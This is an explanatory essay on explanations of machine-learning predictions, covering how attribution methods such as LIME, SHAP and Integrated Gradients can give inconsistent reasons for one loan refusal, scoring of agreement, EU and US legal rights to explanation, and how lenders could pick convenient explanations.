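# Explanations of machine-learning predictions for laypeople and experts: consistency across methods and hyperparameters

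## What an explanation of a prediction is, and who reads it

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is an account of why a trained model produced a particular output for a particular input. Interest in such explanations goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, as Broniatowski recounts in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and it revived after complex models spread into lending, medicine and housing. The field is now called explainable AI, or XAI. Many of its methods are post hoc, meaning that they compute a simpler description of what a trained model did without changing the model. Each method has settings that somebody must choose, and two methods often explain the same prediction differently. Consistency is the degree to which explanations of one prediction agree when the method, its settings, the random seed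 or the training run changes. Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes.

For example, a bank may use a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and lend only if the estimate is at least 0.50. An applicant whose estimate is 0.20 is refused. A feature attribution explains that estimate by assigning each input feature a number for its contribution. In explanation A, the contributions are debt −0.30, income −0.20, late payments −0.15, loan size −0.05 and account age +0.02. A negative number means the feature lowered the estimate. The five numbers sum to −0.68, so if the model's average estimate for some comparison group is 0.88, they account for the whole drop to 0.20.

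Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call such explanations additive and write them as g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ′, where φ₀ is the starting value, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and zᵢ′ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Most models cannot run with the income field blank, so an explainer (a method together with its settings) has to substitute something for an absent feature. The substitute is called the baseline, or the background when it is a whole set of inputs.

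### How the main methods work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the ability to query the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based it on the idea that a complicated model may be roughly linear close to one input. The algorithm makes many altered copies of the input, runs each through the model, and weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. It then fits a linear model with at most K features to the weighted results, and the coefficients are the explanation. Text is altered by removing some words, and images by greying out some patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. The user has to choose the number of copies, the distance measure, σ, K and how to divide the input into removable pieces. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in a timing example,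 kept K constant and left other values to future work. They considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the applicant's features to the model one at a time. The estimate starts at the background average, moves with each feature and ends at 0.20. How far a feature moves it can depend on which features came earlier, so the SHAP value is the average move over all possible orders:

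φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features and S runs over the sets that leave out feature i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the background. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution has all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's number does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They named the last property "consistency", an unfortunate name because the property compares two models and does not concern whether two explanations of one prediction agree.

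That uniqueness holds only once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output among inputs that share the known values, and then simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is then its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. Suppose the model adds 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income and the applicant earns $30,000. Her income gets −0.20 against a background averaging $50,000 and −0.06 against one averaging $36,000, and both values are calculated correctly.

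The exact calculation also grows quickly, from 32 subsets for five features to over a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the values by weighted regression. The user chooses which background rows to use, how many, and how many subsets to sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used at most 1,024 subsets and 100 background rows, a size they describe as widely used in the official tutorials.

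Gradient methods use the model's derivatives, so they work on neural networks but not on random forests or boosted trees. The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned it into a saliency map, a picture of which pixels most affect the score for a class. The method draws no samples, but it still requires choices about how to compute the map. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score instead of the probability, took absolute values, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and averaged the maps of ten cropped and reflected copies of the image. Taking absolute values hides whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

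A gradient can also be zero for a feature that clearly affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although only the input could have raised the output. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output.

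A computer approximates the average with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. A user can check whether the number of steps is sufficient, because the attributions should sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but there is no comparable test for the choice of baseline. For images, a black picture and a picture of random noise both represent the absence of objects, and *IG2* (2024), which proposes a variant of the method, reports no consensus on which baseline is best. The equivalent for a loan application is not obvious, because an application of all zeros has no income, which counts against the applicant, and no debt, which counts in the applicant's favor.

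Grad-CAM applies to image networks built from convolutional layers, which hold grids of numbers (feature maps) recording where in the picture a pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the gradient of a class score with respect to each map in a chosen layer and average it over the grid to get one weight per map. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the last convolutional layer of the VGG network, which software stretches over the image. The user chooses the layer and the class, and both choices affect the heatmap. Maps from shallower layers separated the classes much less well, and a photograph of a cat and a dog gives one heatmap for "cat" and another for "dog". Without the step that removes negative totals, the maps spilled beyond the object.

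### Three kinds of reader

Researchers have grouped the readers of explanations in several ways. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divides them into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and notes that users, unlike the other groups, mostly do not contribute to the literature. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports a division by expertise into AI experts, data or domain experts, and AI novices. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) separates developers, validators, operators and subjects, and warns against grouping readers by professional title, because people with different titles can have the same goal. That warning seems right, and for studying consistency the useful way to group readers is by what they intend to do with the explanation, which gives practitioners, domain experts and laypeople.

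Practitioners build models or run explanation methods, and many read explanations to find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. Sundararajan and colleagues found a different kind of fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features. A practitioner who doubts an explanation can change a setting and rerun the method.

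A domain expert, such as a doctor or loan officer, is trained in the field of the decision but not necessarily in machine learning, and wants to check the output against professional knowledge. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can judge that list without knowing how the model works. Sundararajan and colleagues expected retina specialists to use attributions on eye scans to decide borderline grades.

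The form of an explanation matters to readers who have domain knowledge but no machine-learning expertise. Broniatowski imagines a system that advises a physician against prescribing antibiotics. The explanation could be a list of regression coefficients leading to a 5–10% probability of bacterial illness, or a statement that the drug would almost certainly not help and could do harm. He expects these readers to find the coefficients confusing. They can check an explanation against what they know, but a list of symptoms may match medical knowledge perfectly and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

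A layperson has neither kind of training and is often the person the decision is about. She wants to contest the outcome or change it, and the changes she could make to obtain a different decision are called recourse. In Broniatowski's example, a rejected rental applicant can act on being told that she lacks a rental history but can do little with the classifier's coefficients. In the interviews behind *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), end users get a deliberately simple explanation, such as that a balance is too low, and developers or auditors get more detail as they trace the decision back through earlier steps. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which discusses credit scoring, argues that explanation tools serve developers, that their output is alien to people without machine-learning experience, and that technical detail alone does not give a credit applicant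 knowledge to act on.

The three groups can overlap, since a developer may also know medicine, and regulators and auditors do not fit well into any of them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators' and auditors' demand for formality can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. The refused applicant has a more basic difficulty, because she normally receives one short list of reasons and has no way to produce another.

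### What can vary while the prediction stays the same

Her estimate can stay at 0.20 while four things that the explanation depends on change, one of which is the method. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, whereas a Shapley calculation assigns half to each. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

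An explanation method can be run with different hyperparameters, the settings described above, or with a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. In SHAP, the number of background rows, say 100, is a hyperparameter, and the seed determines which rows are drawn. Hwang and colleagues use a German credit dataset and a refused borrower they call Alice to show the effect of rerunning an explainer. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same trained model and the same application ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

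The model can also change between training runs. If a bank retrains its model with a new seed or different training hyperparameters, such as the depth of its decision trees, the new model may also score this applicant at 0.20 but compute the score differently. Two conflicting explanations can then both be faithful, each to its own model. In ordinary use, rerunning the whole pipeline may change the model and the explainer at once, so the two sources of disagreement are mixed together. Hwang and colleagues separate them by using one seed for training and another for the explainer's background sample, then varying one while holding the other fixed.

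An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong. The plain gradient involves no random choices, so it returns zero every time on the flat function above. Zero is the correct slope at that point, but it is the wrong answer to what raised the output from 0 to 1, and running the method again will not reveal the error.

### Scoring agreement

Suppose a second explainer produces explanation B for the refused applicant. Its attributions sum to −0.38, which added to a starting value of 0.58 also gives 0.20. One linear model with two different backgrounds could produce both lists. The ranks below are by absolute value, as is usual.

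| Feature | A | Rank in A | B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.30 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Income | −0.20 | 2 | −0.06 | 4 |
| Late payments | −0.15 | 3 | −0.20 | 2 |
| Loan size | −0.05 | 4 | +0.12 | 3 |
| Account age | +0.02 | 5 | +0.01 | 5 |

The most common scores for comparing explanations come from interviews in which Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*). Of the 25, 21 counted different top features, 19 counted different signs and 18 counted a different order of features. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial. Bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against it in the second, and the interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted only with the first. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that the raw numbers from different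 methods were not directly comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into scores on the top k features of each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. For k = 3 the lists share debt and late payments, which gives 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Debt alone does, so the score is 1/3.
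- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. Debt and late payments are negative in both, which gives 2/3.

Hwang and colleagues use Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared top features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. Here that is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Unlike the agreement scores, 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

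Spearman correlation compares whole rankings. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The differences for the applicant are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Whether A and B agree now depends on the score. Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as more than trivial when fewer than 75% of features agree, or when the rank correlation is below 0.50. By feature agreement on the top three, at 67%, the applicant's explanations disagree. By Spearman correlation, at 0.7, they do not. The value of k matters just as much:

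| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Jaccard distance | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If a bank reported only the leading reason, the explanations would agree perfectly, but if it reported four, they would list the same four features and rank almost all of them differently.

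Even when two explanations come from the same method, comparing their attribution values does not settle whether they agree. The straight-line distance between A and B is about 0.23, which is hard to interpret without a reference scale. Hwang and colleagues point out that two explanations can be a small distance apart and still have different top features. For example, attributions of −0.201 and −0.200 swap ranks if each moves by 0.001 toward the other, and if they rank third and fourth, one reason on the applicant's letter changes.

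These scores do not reflect all of the conflict between A and B. Loan size counts against the applicant in A and in her favour in B, but sign agreement on the top three features leaves this out because loan size is not among A's top three. A and B also rank income and late payments in opposite orders. Krishna and colleagues allow the user to compute Spearman correlation on chosen features only, and on these two it falls from 0.7 to −1. An applicant deciding whether to look for better-paid work or clear her arrears would care about these two features in particular.

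## What laws and principles ask of an explanation

People who are refused a loan have a legal right to some explanation in both the European Union and the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, gives them this right when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make by relying on an AI system's output. It also creates duties towards the organisations that use such systems. US credit law requires lenders to state their main reasons for refusing a loan.

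### What the person affected can demand

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12(1) requires the organisation responsible for the data to supply this information concisely, intelligibly and in plain language. The regulation does not define "meaningful", but the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the word in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

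An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, and the later dispute was over what it still had to disclose. The Vienna court handling that dispute appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The court believed that nothing less would let anyone verify the "consistency and accuracy" of what the company had told her.

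The Court of Justice reasoned that the right exists so that a person can contest an automated decision, which she cannot properly do unless she understands the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she can follow. The Court held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. This reasoning does not prevent a company from sending the formula along with an explanation, which could help a customer who can afford an expert.

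The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the refused loan applicant that with an income of $60,000 instead of $30,000, and everything else unchanged, her estimate would have risen by 0.30 to 0.50 and the bank would have lent. Anyone with access to the model can check that statement by running the model once. Unlike the number that SHAP assigns to her income, the statement doesn't depend on which background the bank uses. But many statements of this kind are true, and the bank decides which one to send.

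Dun & Bradstreet had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and an Austrian statute generally denied access in such cases. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. The company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the model's estimate, the applicant may have to turn to the AI Act. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* gives people a right to explanation if they consider that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.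 The right covers most of the systems that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit assessment, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The main elements of an officer's decision may include things the model never used, such as an inconsistency in the applicant's documents, so a feature attribution, which covers only the model's inputs, would not always be enough.

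A recital to the Act, in the unofficial copy published by Springlex (2024), adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer federation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), interprets this in practical terms and wants Article 86 explanations to let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates this summer's amendments, gives the date as 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations on many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whatever the Omnibus did not postpone applies from 2 August, according to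 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that the right has to wait until the rules on those systems take effect. The GDPR right already applies. The Commission's wider package would amend the GDPR too, but those changes were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force, as White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

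In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles credit applicants to the reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored" (quoted in Broniatowski). Under the official commentary, as reproduced by the trade association CDIA, lenders must give the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. A US lender might therefore comply by giving a true reason that puzzles the applicant, whereas the GDPR requires companies to give an explanation the applicant can understand.

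The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 the CFPB took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. Its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the official sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed its published view that a complicated model does not excuse vague reasons, but lenders must still give their principal reasons, because a circular interprets the law and cannot change it.

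### What professional users must receive

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use high-risk systems, and the staff they assign to oversight. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer, and its loan officers are domain experts in the sense used here. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, the supplier must design the system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. That qualifier seems to allow systems with no such capabilities. The instructions must also give figures for the system's accuracy and robustness, but these need not cover its explanations.

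In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires the supplier to enable loan officers to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. The article mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account. These duties do not apply yet, so a loan officer who wants to know why a score is low depends on whatever the supplier chose to build. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

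### Accuracy is required, agreement is not

None of these provisions mentions a specific explanation method, a hyperparameter, a baseline or a seed, and none requires two explanations of the same decision to agree. Most do contain wording about accuracy.

| Provision | Reader | Wording closest to an accuracy requirement | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as the Court interprets it | Person subject to an automated decision | "procedure and principles actually applied" | Applies |
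| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Start date uncertain |
| Regulation B | Refused credit applicant | factors "actually considered or scored" | Applies, without the CFPB's circulars |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using the system | "concise, complete, correct and clear information" | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
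| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | able "to correctly interpret" the output | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The wording of the GDPR and Regulation B in effect requires explanations to be faithful to the model, because it rules out reasons that the model did not use. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) repeats a criticism from 2017 that rights to explanation offer weak guarantees because they do not require this faithfulness. That criticism is hard to maintain for the GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires a description of the procedure "actually applied". Leonelli also calls consistent, reproducible reasoning a legal requirement in institutional settings, but he cites no provision for this, and the provisions above contain no such rule. He is also concerned with slightly different inputs that receive very different explanations, not with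 different explainers that give different explanations for the same input.

Requiring explanations to be faithful does not make them consistent, because a refusal can have more than one accurate list of principal reasons. Only features that lowered the applicant's estimate can be reasons for refusing her. A letter with two reasons would name debt and income if the bank used explanation A, and debt and late payments if it used explanation B. With three reasons, the letters would name the same features in a different order. Both letters would be accurate in that the model used every feature they named. The ranking of the reasons depends partly on whom the bank compares her with, although Regulation B refers to "the principal reasons" as if their ranking were a fact about the decision.

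The Court came closest to addressing consistency when it considered the mismatch between CK's good score and her refusal. If the company had reached one result by "equal weighting" and another in the profiling behind the refusal, it owed her an explanation of the difference. That part of the judgment concerns two different results, so a court would have to extend it before an applicant could rely on it in a case where the score stays the same and only the stated reasons change.

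### The argument for requiring consistency

The argument for going further than the law is that the applicant cannot check her explanation. She receives only one and cannot rerun the explainer. She does not know that another method or setting would have given other reasons, and she could not judge their assumptions if she did. The bank can compare methods and settings and judge their assumptions, and it has an interest in what she reads. Her explanation may therefore reflect the bank's choices as well as the model's behaviour. She cannot separate the two, so somebody should ensure that other reasonable choices would have led to the same reasons.

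Applicants normally receive one explanation, but this is a practice that could change. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou report in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that Bove and colleagues see a benefit for loan applicants in having several explanations, provided they receive all of them. The GDPR also lets people repeat a request for access at reasonable intervals, but the provisions do not require the bank to use a different explainer the next time, so it could send the same letter again.

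The claim that an applicant cannot rerun the explainer herself is stronger. The Court accepted that a company need not disclose its full algorithm, and disputed secrets go to an authority or court instead of to her. An authority that obtained the model could rerun the explainer for her, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong. CK had good grounds for suspicion because she had both a favourable score and a refusal, whereas an applicant who reads a single plausible list of reasons has no comparable warning.

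One sentence in the letter could tell her which explanation method was used and that others might rank the reasons differently. It is less clear whether this would help her, since she would have to decide how much the difference matters, and only studies of lay readers can establish how well people do that.

The applicant probably cannot judge the methods' assumptions, and she is not the only one. Goethals and colleagues point out that there is no mathematically unique way to determine how important each feature was to a black-box model's decision, so every attribution method has to rely on assumptions. Research they cite found that most developers choose an explanation by arbitrary heuristics such as personal preference. A practitioner may discover that A and B differ because they use different backgrounds and still have no reason to call either one correct. The bank's advantage over the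 applicant may therefore come largely from choosing the explanation rather than from knowing the right one, since there may not be a single right one.

### How a bank could choose its explanation

Goethals and colleagues describe three ways an issuer of explanations can get a more convenient one without changing the model or the data. The issuer can switch to another method, although this may attract attention if one customer receives a list of features and the next is told what would have changed the outcome. Changing a method's settings is harder to notice because the format stays the same. With LIME, the issuer can change the number of altered copies or the kernel width, and Shapley values have many implementations that give significantly different results. Finally, if a method draws random samples, the issuer can run it repeatedly and keep the most convenient result.

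A bank may not need many runs of an explainer to get a list of reasons that omits an awkward one. Suppose that the awkward reason has a 10% chance of dropping off the list in each run, independently of the other runs. If the bank runs the explainer twenty times, the probability of getting at least one list without that reason is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Documentation that recorded only the method and its settings would look normal, because both would be the same in all twenty runs.

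Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome, give an issuer at least as much choice. Goethals and colleagues ran several algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the bank account feature, and another changed only the feature for other investments. A third changed all fourteen features, including sex, and one found no counterfactual. By switching between algorithms, an issuer could make any of the features appear in the explanation.

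The main danger they discuss is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair. They imagine a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. A rejected customer might have received the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if she had earned twice as much. The bank tells her only about the income. Software such as DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, makes this very easy because its user can specify which features may appear. If the bank leaves out the demographic ones, no explanation will reveal the discrimination. Other motives they list include avoiding blame, discouraging unwanted applicants and steering customers towards whatever is most profitable.

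A faithfulness requirement would not catch all of this, because the selected explanations are still technically correct, as Goethals and colleagues stress. Their bank is hypothetical, and they aim to examine the risk before companies adopt these methods widely. The opportunity to manipulate explanations is well documented, but the examples do not show how often companies use it. Goethals and colleagues also set aside cases where an issuer picks an unhelpful explanation by accident, which may be just as bad for the applicant. If a programmer left a default setting in place and another default would have given the applicant different reasons, she has the same problem as if the bank had intended it. The argument for consistency therefore does not depend on bad faith.

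How much consistency matters depends on the relationship between those who give an explanation and those who receive it. Bordt and colleagues, whose work Goethals and colleagues discuss, distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. Data scientists who debug their own company's model share a goal, and conflicting explanations may help them because each can point to a different fault. Requiring the explanations to agree would hinder that work. A customer who wants to show that a bank's loan refusal was discriminatory is in an adversarial context, since the bank has reason to prefer an explanation that hides the discrimination. The two may still share an interest in recourse if the bank wants her to return as a good borrower. The case for consistency is therefore strongest when she wants to contest the decision.

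Bordt and colleagues go further and conclude that post hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts. Leonelli broadly agrees. He thinks a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a separate procedure, and that decisions should instead be built on reasoning people can inspect from the start. Goethals and colleagues currently see no manipulation problem with inherently transparent models such as small decision trees. If a bank can use such a model while losing little accuracy, that may be better than making explainers agree.

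If the bank keeps its complex model, a consistency requirement would limit its freedom to choose an explanation, but agreement between methods would not guarantee that the explanation is true. Goethals and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues modified biased classifiers so that LIME and SHAP both gave harmless-looking explanations while the classifiers stayed biased. A simpler safeguard would be for the bank to fix its method, settings and seed before any applications arrive, so that it could not pick a convenient result case by case. The bank could still fix them in a way that suits it, which a comparison across reasonable alternatives would address. Somebody would have to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and auditors would have to decide how to report the results.

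### Different versions for different readers

One objection to the idea is that a single explanation cannot serve both a loan officer and an applicant. Broniatowski offers some support for this from experimental psychology in a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He finds that people differ systematically in how much they prefer detailed explanations to a simpler account of what a result means, and he concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different types of user. In his view, whether a result is explainable depends on who the user is. He gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. A detailed explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, but the driver needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic.

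The objection is right about the form of explanations, and the law already takes a similar approach, with plain language for the person affected and technical documentation for the bank. But explanations can differ in form and still be consistent. The driver and the mechanic receive different amounts of detail about the same fault, and the two accounts don't contradict each other. A bank could likewise compute explanation A once, show the officer all five numbers and tell the applicant that debt and income counted most against her.

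If the officer's screen shows explanation A but the software that writes the letters uses B, the officer and the applicant see different reasons. The letter names debt and late payments, but when the applicant calls to ask about her late payments, the officer sees income ranked above them. A sensible rule would be that anyone who has the detailed version must be able to derive the short one from it. A bank could still mislead applicants under this rule by dropping a sensitive feature from the short version, since the omission would not contradict the long one.

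### Whether laypeople have to be served at all

Some people who work on AI safety think that, for their purposes, explanations need only be useful to technical staff, because specialists are the ones who investigate whether a model has acquired goals its developers did not intend. Specialists can learn a method's limits and interpret its output carefully, much as good statisticians avoid misusing statistical tests. Others reply that non-technical users will sometimes need to inspect a model too. For example, if a model keeps adapting after release, its users may be the ones in a position to notice that it decided something for the wrong reason.

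The narrower view is reasonable for a developer examining what drives a model's behavior, since no refused customer needs an explanation. It does not suit decisions about credit or employment, because the people affected have a right to contest them and, as the Court of Justice reasoned, cannot properly do so without understanding the reasons.

A weaker version does carry over, in which specialists check explanations for people who cannot check them themselves. The Court's treatment of trade secrets already gives authorities and courts access to information that the customer may never see, and an authority could use it to check whether the reasons she was given stay the same when the settings change. The comparison with statistics suggests some caution about relying on expertise, because many trained practitioners misuse statistical tests, and the developers who choose between conflicting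 explanations by personal preference are technical staff too.

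## Theory: why methods and hyperparameters give different explanations

An explainer's target is the value it would return with unlimited computation. Two explanations of one prediction by one fixed model can differ because the explainers have different targets, in which case both may be correct. They can also differ because the explainers estimate the same target from a limited number of samples, and at least one estimate is inaccurate. Unlimited computation would eliminate only the second kind of difference.

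The bank can reduce estimation error by running the model more times. If its explainers have different targets, more runs only make each explainer's estimate of its own target more precise, and someone still has to decide which target to report in the applicant's letter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five such decisions: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare against, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the layers of a network.

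### One input, two baselines

A model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, outputs 3 for the input (3, 1). The gradient at this input is (1, 3), because a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount, while a small increase in x₂ raises it by three times as much. By this measure, x₂ matters more than x₁.

Shapley values also need a baseline. Suppose it is (1, 0), where the output is 0. If x₁ changes to its actual value first, the output stays at 0, and changing x₂ then adds 3. If x₂ changes first, the output rises to 1, and changing x₁ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

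If the baseline is instead (0, 0.5), the output there is also 0. Revealing x₁ first adds 1.5, and x₂ then adds another 1.5. Revealing x₂ first adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 3. The averages are 2.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂, so the ranking is reversed. The calculation involved no sampling, and the attributions account for the same rise from 0 to 3 in both cases.

Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers. For this function, its attribution to x₁ is the change in x₁ times the average of x₂ along the path, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the baseline (1, 0) and 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 from the baseline (0, 0.5). The attribution here therefore depends on the baseline but not on which of the two methods is used.

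A baseline of all zeros would give 1.5 to each feature, but it isn't necessarily neutral, because what zero means often depends on how somebody coded the data. If a dataset codes women as 1 and men as 0, a linear model that uses gender gives a woman a nonzero attribution for it against a zero baseline. If the codes are reversed and the predictions stay the same, her attribution is zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a baseline of average values avoids this dependence on coding. However, the mean and the median can lead to different attributions, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes.

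A faithfulness score may not show which baseline to use either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations. In tests on two kinds of physical data, replacing a zero baseline with each sample's own mean did not meaningfully change the measured faithfulness. For one sample of fluid flow, however, the two baselines gave very different attributions. One would expect this if each baseline corresponds to a different question and the method is about equally good at answering both.

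### Correlated features and interactions

Even with a fixed background, a Shapley explainer needs a rule for filling in absent features when the features are correlated. Suppose the bank records each applicant's rent, the model doesn't use it, and rent is perfectly correlated with income. Income lowered the refused applicant's estimate by 0.20 against a background averaging $50,000. The marginal version of the explainer fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, so it assigns −0.20 to income and 0 to rent. The conditional version averages only over people who share the known values, so whichever of her income and rent is revealed first moves the average by −0.20, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets −0.10.

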